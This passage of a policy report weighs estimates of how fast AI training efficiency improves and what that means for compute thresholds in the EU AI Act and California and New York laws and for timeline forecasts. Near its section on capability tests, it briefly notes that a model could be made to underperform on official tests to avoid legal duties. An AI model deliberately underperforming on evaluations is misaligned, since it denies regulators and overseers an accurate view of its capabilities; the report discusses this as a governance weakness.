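| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
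| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but scores only 9 points above guessing on GPQA. Epoch AI estimates that the saving in pre-training compute is several-fold on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH. It expects a several-fold saving across a broad set of skills, though it calls the evidence patchy.

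Whether to include distilled models depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know how soon a small developer could match an existing model should include them, since the teacher model already exists. A forecaster who wants to know how good the next state-of-the-art model will be should leave them out, because copying a model doesn't give the copy abilities beyond the teacher's. Scher's *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* calls gains in matching existing models catch-up progress and gains in the best models progress at the frontier.

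### Next-word prediction, 2012 to 2023

Most later estimates start from one study. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models with known size, training data and publication date, and compared how well they predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles and in an older text collection, Penn Treebank. The measure is the loss L, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. They fitted

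L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β,

where N_eff and D_eff are the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. Both grow exponentially with the publication date even if the real N and D stay the same, and the speed of that growth is the gain in efficiency. If effective parameters double every T_N months and effective data every T_D months, effective compute doubles every 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D) months.

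The compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a fall of 2.8x per year (2^(12/8)), with a range of 1.8x to 5.3x. The unrounded figures, 8.4 months with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, raise the upper limit to 6.3x. Epoch AI's review reports a later calculation on updated data that widened the interval to between 1.5x and 64x.

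The estimate covers only pre-training. It can't separate better algorithms from better data, and it assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Economist Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this last assumption, the true growth rate could be as little as one-ninth of the estimate, an objection the review treats as serious.

### Exam scores instead of word prediction

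Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used scores on MMLU-Pro for 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, leaving out reasoning models. Their regression is

logit(score) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + error.

The period effect measures how much scores rose at equal compute, and 10^(period effect / β) converts it into the reduction in compute needed for a given score. With a period effect of 0.692 and β of 0.789, a given score needed 7.5 times less compute in the last period than in the first. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, which gives a reduction of about 3.5x a year. The same method gives an 11-fold reduction on MATH level 5, or about 4.4x a year.

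The effect for the second period, October 2023 to June 2024, was already 0.702, so all of the estimated gain came between the first period and the second. Data ending in mid-2024 would have given an estimate of about 10x a year. The uncertainty around each effect is large enough that there may have been some progress in the last period.

Differences between developers further complicate the estimates. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did. Among models from the same major developer and period, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, and 186 times as efficient on MATH level 5.

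With differences that large, tracking the smallest model above a fixed score gives extreme results, as tracking the cheapest model does for prices. The compute needed to train a model that scores 15% on MMLU-Pro (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. The 50-fold fall ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by removing parts of a larger model and training what remained to imitate the original, so part of that fall comes from distillation.

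Epoch AI's *Rosetta Stone* paper excludes distilled models and measures capability on a scale that pools 38 benchmarks. It assumes that capability equals k × ln(compute) + b, where b represents the quality of the methods and data. It estimates k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe. Among record-setting models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, that gives an efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

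The choice of model family affects that calculation more than anything else. The first two Llama generations give estimates of 5x and 4x, and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Extra compute improved capability less in Llama 3.1, so better methods account for more of the industry's progress in the equation. The full range of estimates is 1x to 50x.

Scher's catch-up estimate is higher because it includes distilled and reasoning models. For each level of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Scher fitted a line to the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median rate for 2023 to 2025 is 16x a year, and a subjectively weighted average is 57x. Rates for individual levels range from 2x to about 30,000x, which reflects how few models each line contains. The 30,000x line is based on six models spread over seven months.

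A commenter suspected that the result came from two wasteful starting points, xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the median stayed at 16x while the weighted average fell to 44x. Scher's best guess for the following year was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

Gains tend to be faster on mathematics benchmarks than on general tests, and some tasks show hardly any. In Epoch AI's comparison of reasoning models with their predecessors, about a tenth of the benchmarks showed no improvement. Scores barely changed on a creative writing test and on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. None of these studies gives a separate rate for coding, so applying the rate for mathematics or next-word prediction to coding would be a guess.

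### Retraining old recipes

Analysts who compare released models have to guess which improvements came from compute. Retraining models with old methods under controlled conditions avoids this problem. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), an article on the Dwarkesh Podcast's site, Patel and Han chose one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on many combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy question sets.

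Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold over the six years (1.57x a year), less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give. The researchers expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would have given very different numbers, because different data improves scores on those tests.

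Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), used a public competition in which contestants race to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss. Since 2019, efficiency has improved by about 1.6x a year with the data and model size held fixed, or about 2.2x with better data included. The 1.6x figure is similar to Patel and Han's, but theirs includes gains from data, and their figure for recipes alone is 1.24x. Contestants who tune everything for one small model should do better than general-purpose recipes, and Gundlach accepts that some of their tricks won't work on larger models.

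### Gains that depend on scale

An improvement can reduce compute by a small factor in a small training run and by a large factor in a large one. If a new method needs C / f(C) FLOP to match the result the old method gets with C FLOP, then f(C) is its gain at that scale. Using a single yearly rate means assuming that f is the same for every C.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the design that preceded them. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the fitted curves to 2017 training budgets gives a reduction of about 77 times.

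They then extended the curves to 2023 compute budgets, around 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, a better balance between model size and data for 3.7-fold, and all the other changes they studied for 2.6-fold. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1x a year from 2012. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain covers 2014 to 2023, or about 3x a year, so the two studies are closer in their annual rates than in their totals.

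At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, the same methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips under Moore's law. A developer with a small budget could not have gotten most of the improvement implied by the 2.8x rate.

The weak point is how far the results are extrapolated. According to Epoch AI's review, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

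Mertens and colleagues' data suggest the same pattern at much larger scales. For major developers' models, their coefficients imply a 51-fold gain above the median training compute and a 1.7-fold gain below it. Each half contains only 61 models, and the smaller gain is indistinguishable from no gain. Scores also rise more slowly with compute among the large models, so the same rise in score is equivalent to a larger increase in compute.

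Some gains probably shrink with scale instead. Patel and Han suggest that carefully filtering text matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare, and that a large model may do better with more text of lower quality.

The estimated rate also depends on which older method is used for comparison. A modern Transformer that uses only part of its network for each token has an advantage over LSTMs that appears to grow 63% a year as training budgets increase, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about twofold.

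### Effective compute and the rates that fit it

Forecasters combine the two sources of progress in one number:

effective compute = C × r^(t − t₀),

where C is the physical training compute in year t, r is the yearly gain in training-compute efficiency and t₀ is the base year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the physical compute of the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year. After two years that is 25x. An r of 1.6 raises effective compute 64-fold, an r of 2.8 raises it 196-fold, and an r of 6 raises it 900-fold.

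The catch-up rate does not belong in the formula because it includes savings from copying existing models. Using a catch-up rate of 16x would give a factor of 6,400. A rate of price decline does not belong in the formula either. The gain of roughly 10x from the first reasoning models happened once, so a forecast should count it once, not every year.

The table lists rates that can be carried into arguments about thresholds and timelines, with the question each one fits.

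| Yearly rate | Benchmark | Models covered | Source | Question it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8x (1.8x to 5.3x) | Next-word prediction | 2012 to 2023, pre-training only | Ho and colleagues | Past growth of effective compute |
| 3.5x | MMLU-Pro | 2022 to 2025, no reasoning models | Mertens and colleagues | Gains in general exam ability |
| 4.4x | MATH level 5 | 2022 to 2025, no reasoning models | Mertens and colleagues | Gains in mathematics |
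| 6x (1x to 50x) | 38 pooled benchmarks | Record-setting models, none distilled | Epoch AI | Progress of the best models |
| 1.6x (1.5x to 1.65x) | Ten easy question sets | Recipes of 2019 to 2025, up to 10^19 FLOP | Patel and Han | Small runs trained from scratch |
| 16x (best guess 20x, 2x to 200x) | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2023 to 2025, distilled and reasoning models included | Scher | How soon a smaller run matches an existing model |

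Epoch AI's review gives a best guess that training efficiency, including the stages after pre-training, improves about 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, 10x a year would mean a million-fold gain, which the review's author finds hard to explain by changes in model design alone. Better data and gains that grow with scale could help explain the rest, but the author is not sure that they are enough.

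## What the uncertainty means for compute thresholds

Estimates of how fast training-compute efficiency improves range from about 1.6x to 16x a year. The useful life of a compute threshold depends on the true rate, because developers would need years to bring a given capability under the threshold at the low rate but only months at the high rate.

### The numbers in the laws

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the Act's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

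A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of parameters and the quality of the training data (Mishcon de Reya, *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*).

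The Commission must change the threshold when algorithmic improvements or better hardware make a change necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". It does this by delegated act, a rule it can adopt without reopening the law. The version of the Act dated July 27, 2026, which includes that summer's amendments, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

California's law uses a higher compute threshold and adds a revenue test. *California SB 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Everyone who trains such a model must publish a report on it at release and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish and follow a safety framework. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department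 of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, but the Legislature has to make any change.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, now has the same two tests. The 2025 version covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, as well as models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The governor signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the revenue test replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer. The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no distillation clause. A state office must report every year from 2028 and recommend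 any updates. It can write rules to implement the law, but changing the 10^26 figure would probably take another act because the figure is in the statute.

All three laws leave room for disagreement about whether their thresholds should rise or fall. The European Commission aims to single out the most advanced models, according to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also concludes that the EU rule refers to a group of frontier models that changes over time. If the largest training runs keep growing 5x a year, a threshold that tracks them would rise from 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 in two years. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a threshold that tracks a fixed level of capability would instead fall to 1.1 × 10^24 over the same period, about 225 times lower than the threshold that tracks the largest runs.

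### How fast a threshold drifts

Suppose a capability takes C FLOP to reach today and training-compute efficiency improves r-fold a year. After t years the same capability takes

C / r^t.

A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 when r^t = 10, so the waiting time is

t = ln 10 / ln r.

| Yearly gain r | Estimate it is close to | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after two years |
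|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Small models retrained with old recipes | 5.7 | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| 3x | Next-word prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10x | Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training | 1.0 | 10^24 |
| 16x | Catching up with existing models, distillation included | 0.8 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. By December 2026, a new model trained with exactly that much compute should match a 2024 model trained with 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP if r is 1.5, 1.3 × 10^26 if r is 3, and 2.2 × 10^27 if r is 10. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model whose developer had officially reported using more than 10^26 FLOP. So even if r is 3, a developer can now stay below the EU threshold with a model that would have needed more compute in 2024 than any officially reported run they knew of.

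The waiting time also depends on the benchmark. It is 1.8 years at the rate for general exam questions (3.5x a year) and 1.6 years at the rate for hard mathematics (4.4x). California's law addresses other abilities, such as expert-level help with biological weapons, cyberattacks without human supervision and escape from a developer's control. None of the efficiency studies measured r for those abilities.

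Replacing r with a price-decline factor would make the wait look far too short. The 13x yearly decline in the cost of a fixed score would give a wait of 11 months, and the 900x rate would give four.

### Does compute track risk?

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds will probably fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models now often beat much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B. On a public leaderboard, the best scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

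Heim and Koessler reply that a developer can't get around a threshold just by using less compute, because a smaller run with the same methods gives a weaker model. Better methods do lower the compute a capability needs, but Heim and Koessler regard this progress as gradual and think regulators can respond by updating the threshold.

Hooker's examples fit that reply fairly well, since they compare newer small models with older large ones. They also use parameters instead of FLOP, and contamination could have raised some of the leaderboard scores. But compute is a rough guide even among models of the same age. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency within a single developer and period, which is wider than the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds.

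Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy. It correlates with a model's prediction error, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, and each correlation is loose. They defend the threshold only as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. Compute is practical for this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts, a cloud provider can verify it without seeing the model, and only companies that can afford to comply can afford large amounts of it. The EU already uses a similar filter for online platforms, applying its strictest rules to those with at least 45 million monthly users. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) agrees that compute should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions about whether a risk is acceptable.

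This partly answers Hooker's complaint that no government has justified 10^25 or 10^26. Researchers can't reliably predict which abilities appear at which scale, so any number is partly arbitrary, but an arbitrary number does less harm if it only determines which models get examined. But models below the threshold never get examined. *Small models, big threats* (2026) studies models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and argues that the harmful campaigns it examined need only modest compute, which complicates rules aimed at high-compute models. Heim and Koessler would address many such harms through separate laws on how people use AI, which apply regardless of training compute.

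Hooker also objects that the laws don't define FLOP precisely enough. It is unclear how to count a system that combines several separately trained models, or a model that one developer trains and another continues to train. Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method matters little when compute grows 4x a year. That is reasonable for small discrepancies, since a twofold counting error equals about eight months of drift at 3x a year, but less so when the dispute is over whether to count a whole stage of development.

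The objections are strongest for specialised models. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. By mid-2024, one model had exceeded this threshold by a factor of six without an obvious change in risk. Hooker points out that a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure that a compute threshold makes sense in biology.

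### Wider access and a higher frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of better compute efficiency. The access effect lets more developers afford a given capability, and the performance effect gives every developer a better model for the same money. Because the largest investors also get better models, they tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others reproduce them later.

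This makes a high compute threshold useful as an early warning, even though it will miss the later copies. The waiting times in the table show how long the warning lasts. If the compute needed falls 3x a year, a follower limited to 10^25 FLOP can match a leader's 10^26 FLOP model in about two years. Governments can use that time to test the leader's model and prepare defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. If the compute needed falls 10x a year, they have one year.

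The dollar cost of reaching a capability falls faster than the compute it requires. Heim and Koessler put the compute cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million in 2024, and they cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At r = 3, a capability that cost $70 million would cost about $3.5 million after 2.1 years, because it would need a tenth of the compute at half the price.

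Only the first of those two factors weakens the threshold. Cheaper hardware doesn't change what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do, but it brings more companies, including smaller ones, above the threshold. Heim and Koessler therefore find the AI Act's mention of hardware ambiguous. If anything, cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold to spare small developers, though this would increase risk.

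Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. In practice, leaders have increased their spending faster than others, which gives more warning before others catch up. Publishing a leading model's weights ends that warning period at once, and distillation shortens it. At the catch-up rate of 16x a year, followers would be only ten months behind. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI with a fraction of the training compute, "at least on some benchmarks".

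### Compute spent after training

The laws differ on which compute outside the main training run counts. The AI Act's introductory text includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The California and New York definitions include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but don't name synthetic data. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 FLOP to generate training text with one model and another 9 × 10^25 to train a new model on it, the total would be 1.8 × 10^26 under the EU's approach. Under a narrow reading of the state definitions, it would be 9 × 10^25, which is below their threshold.

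Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only the compute used in the main training run, since fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it and at most about 14% for a language model. Reasoning models have weakened the case for this. OpenAI's o1 improved steadily as the company used more compute for reinforcement learning. Developers can also have a model work at length on problems, train a new model on the results, and repeat the cycle. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, by playing games using a search through possible moves and then training to predict the moves the search had chosen.

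None of the three laws counts the compute that users spend when they run a model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective training compute = pre-training compute + 0.7 × extra compute per task.

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual compute per task would perform almost like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 is 26.8. By the same rule, a model at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 27 times the usual compute per task to match one at the California threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Training methods that improve 3x a year would take about two years to close that gap.

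This substitution has limits. Many techniques stop improving answers after a certain amount of extra compute, though Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. Long reasoning also helps most on tasks with many steps or checkable answers. If each task takes 100 times the compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The gap in the law therefore probably matters more for harms that require solving a few very hard problems, such as finding one serious software flaw, than for harms that require huge volumes of output.

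If the cost of reaching a fixed score keeps falling by a factor of 13 each year, a result that takes $10,000 of computation today will cost about $60 in two years. A user who can't afford to get that result from a small model today may soon be able to.

Counting users' compute toward the threshold would be hard, because the same model would then be covered or exempt depending on how someone used it. Ord considers a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models trained to make good use of long reasoning, but warns that it would complicate the law and make its boundaries less clear. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and cheap fine-tuning alongside heavy use as ways around a threshold, so a second threshold would solve only part of the problem.

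### Revising the number

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold on a schedule, but this requires an estimate of the true yearly gain, r. If a regulator assumes a gain of a, then after t years the threshold is too low by a factor of (a/r)^t if a is greater than r, and too high by a factor of (r/a)^t if a is less than r.

Suppose the true gain is 3x a year and the threshold starts at 10^26. After two years, the threshold should be 1.1 × 10^25. A regulator who assumed 10x would have lowered it to 10^24, which is 11 times too low. One who assumed 1.5x would have lowered it only to 4.4 × 10^25, which is four times too high.

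Setting a threshold too low may add fewer models than the size of the error suggests. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 there will be 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26, so lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would only about double the number of models covered. But both counts rise by more each year, so a regulator's workload grows even if the threshold stays the same.

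Frequent reviews limit the drift. Heim and Koessler recommend one at least every couple of months. At 10x a year, the drift is about 1.5x over two months and 10x between yearly reviews like California's, before counting the time the Legislature needs. But the evidence doesn't arrive that quickly. A regulator who followed Mertens and colleagues' exam data closely would have cut the threshold sharply in mid-2024 and then stopped, because the measured gains stopped.

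A threshold can also adjust automatically. Heim and Koessler mention one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Hooker prefers to examine the top 5% to 10% of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty relative to median income. These designs need no estimate of r, but as the leading models advance, they stop covering older capabilities. If 30% of models could help someone build a weapon, a rule for the top 10% would miss at least two thirds of them.

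Writing the threshold in effective compute would make every decision depend on an uncertain estimate of r. After two years, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 2.3 × 10^25 if r is 1.5 and 10^27 if r is 10, so two auditors with different estimates of r could place it on opposite sides of 10^26. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now.

### Testing capabilities instead

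A capability test does not depend on r, because it covers any model that reaches the required score, however little compute the model used. The AI Act already allows such tests, since the Commission can use "indicators and benchmarks" to judge high-impact capabilities.

If a law covers models that reach a set benchmark score, the choice of benchmark determines which models it covers. DeepSeek-R1 and the three smaller models distilled from it all score above 80% on MATH, so a threshold of 80% would cover even the one with 1.5 billion parameters. A threshold of 50% on GPQA would cover only R1 and the largest distilled model.

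The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Judging this by benchmark scores would wrongly include some cheap models, which can match the most advanced ones on a saturated test or on a contaminated one whose questions they have memorised.

If benchmark scores trigger legal obligations, developers also have a reason to want low scores. A developer could make its model underperform on the official test, or contest the EU's presumption by citing tests on which the model does poorly. The developer of a model like Phi 4, which is strong on exams and weaker on other tests, could cite those other tests. Keeping test questions private protects against memorisation, but it can't stop a developer from making its model underperform.

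Nobody can run a capability test before the model exists. California's law tells the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can know before training that they are covered, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute thresholds do better than capability tests on all three criteria. Capability tests work better as a second stage, for models that already exceed a compute threshold, so an error in r still affects which models get tested.

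### Revenue tests

Revenue is easy to verify and doesn't depend on benchmarks or on r. But in California and New York, the revenue test only narrows the law. A developer has the heavier duties if it has both a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million, so a rich company that trains an equally capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations avoids those duties. A revenue test could correct for drift only if it replaced the compute test, and then the law would also cover large companies' harmless models.

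A revenue test also misses small developers, who gain the most from the access effect. California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The distillation clause that New York dropped would have covered some of these models. The clause's $5 million minimum corresponds to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a fourteenth of the current threshold.

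### Which way each design errs

| Design | If regulators overestimate r | If regulators underestimate r |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | They may lower it without need | It misses more capable models every year |
| Scheduled cuts | The threshold falls too far and covers harmless models | The threshold stays too high and misses capable models |
| Number tied to the largest run | They set it too far below the leader and cover too many models | They set it too close to the leader and miss followers |
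| Capability test after a compute filter | They test many weak models | Capable models below the filter go untested |
| Revenue test | They lower the revenue limit too soon and burden small companies | Small companies that have caught up stay exempt |

The harm from each kind of error depends on the duties that apply above the threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that crude measures should trigger cheap requirements and precise measures costly ones. While estimates of r differ this much, their argument favours a low compute threshold that triggers a simple notification, with expensive duties only after a capability test. Lowering the notification threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP would allow for two years of drift even at 10x a year. But a 10^24 run cost only about $700,000 at 2024 prices, so start-ups and research groups would have to file too.

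## What the uncertainty means for AI timelines

Forecasters use the rate of efficiency gains to project AI capabilities and to estimate when AI will cost less than a human worker. Some also model a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces those gains. An error in the rate can shift a forecast by months or by decades, depending on where the rate enters the calculation.

### Projecting effective compute

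Tom Davidson's takeoff report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, calculates the effective compute of the largest training run as

software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

Because these quantities multiply, their logarithmic growth rates add. A forecaster estimates how much effective compute a capability needs, then divides the remaining gap, in logs, by the sum of the rates to get the time remaining.

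Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* takes its baseline efficiency rate from computer vision, where the compute needed for a given performance fell by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5x (80% interval 1.8x to 6x). Other kinds of model may progress at a different pace, so the analysts multiply the baseline by a factor from an internal poll.

Correcting the assumed rates of progress can move a forecast by about a decade. Davidson's model first forecast artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI that can do almost everything) for 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had expected, and the same model with newer data gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The change in the efficiency rate accounts for only part of that shift. *GATE* (2025), an Epoch AI model in which research on chips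 and software raises effective compute, gives 2034 with its median settings.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, now uses recent trends to estimate how much effective compute a capability needs. In its current model, described in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group assumes that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises linearly with the log of effective compute. It then matches the current growth of effective compute to the index's current growth of 15 points a year.

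This makes the efficiency rate irrelevant while the trend holds. A capability 45 points above today's best model arrives in three years whether efficiency improves 1.6x or 10x a year, because the analyst has already assumed that each year's total growth, whatever its size, adds 15 points. The rate matters once physical compute grows more slowly than its recent 5x a year. The table shows the years until the 45-point gain if compute growth changes today and efficiency gains continue as before.

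| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute keeps growing 5x a year | Compute growth slows to 2x | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 3.0 | 5.4 | 13.3 |
| 2.8x | 3.0 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| 10x | 3.0 | 3.9 | 5.1 |

The last column probably understates the delay, because researchers need compute to test new methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that efficiency gains depend on the compute spent on experiments. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an AI completes 50% of the time. In their model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. OpenAI's spending projections imply that compute growth slows from about 2028, and on that path a one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay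 is seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues also estimated the effect of extra compute on the time horizon from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and attributed the remaining growth in the horizon to better methods. This implies an efficiency gain of about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9x to 37x. Their forecast does not need this rate, so its date is much less uncertain than the rate. The date depends more on whether extra compute keeps lengthening the horizon at the same pace. When they allowed for diminishing returns, the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

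### When AI speeds up its own research

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa assumes that efficiency was improving 5x a year in January 2026. Kwa describes the model's inputs as "basically educated guesses", drawn from other forecasts and from asking around. Kwa also assumes that training and use become more efficient at the same rate, although measured prices have often fallen much faster than training compute.

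The yearly growth in software efficiency S is

growth = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β,

up to a constant that sets the starting rate. L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI does. As f rises, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, so research speeds up. The exponent β measures how much harder further gains become as S rises. The share f follows an S-shaped curve in the log of effective compute, and a parameter called 1/v sets how much effective compute each step of automation takes.

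With f and 1/v at the middle of Kwa's ranges, going from 37.5% to 99% automation takes about a two-million-fold rise in effective compute. The table gives the date of 99% automation for several starting efficiency rates. One column keeps the rate constant, and the other uses Kwa's full equations with the remaining parameters at the middle of their ranges. Both use Kwa's path for compute, which grows 2.6x a year until 2029 and then more slowly.

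| Efficiency gain in January 2026 | Rate stays constant | Kwa's equations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | Early 2038 | Spring 2034 |
| 2.8x | End of 2033 | Mid-2033 |
| 5x | End of 2031 | Start of 2033 |
| 10x | Summer 2030 | Summer 2032 |

The same range of starting rates moves the date by more than seven years in one column and by less than two in the other. In Kwa's equations, a faster start uses up the easier gains sooner, so growth then slows, while a slower start leaves more of them for later. Within a few years, the growth rate depends mainly on β and how fast research inputs grow.

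The AI Futures Project's current model forecasts the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its favoured method extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. A simplified version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

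Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, uses a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20x. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing only the doubling time to 3.5 months gives 15 months, and changing only the requirement to 32x, the full model's median, gives 25 months. The formula has no separate efficiency rate because the doubling time already combines the effects of more compute and better methods, as the ECI's rise of 15 points a year does.

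Estimates of what happens after AI takes over its own research depend much more on the historical rate. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that systems able to automate AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. They treat a tenfold rise in effective compute as about a year of recent progress, half of it from software, which implies an efficiency gain of about 3.2x a year. Eight years of such progress in one year would be a gain of 3.2^8, or about 10,000-fold. The same speed-up would give a gain of only 43-fold if the historical rate was 1.6x a year, and 100-million-fold if it was 10x.

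They also estimate that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. If progress ran at a constant eight times the historical rate, the first 6 orders of magnitude would take a year and a half using their estimate of that rate, 3.7 years if it was 1.6x a year, and nine months if it was 10x a year.

Progress would probably not stay at that constant speed. Davidson and Houlden give a probability of about 60% that it would accelerate after the initial jump, at least for a while. Whether it does depends on how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. If research input had doubled every year, the threshold for acceleration would be an efficiency gain of 2x a year. A measured gain of 1.6x would then imply that progress slows down, and 2.8x that it speeds up, so two benchmarks could give opposite answers.

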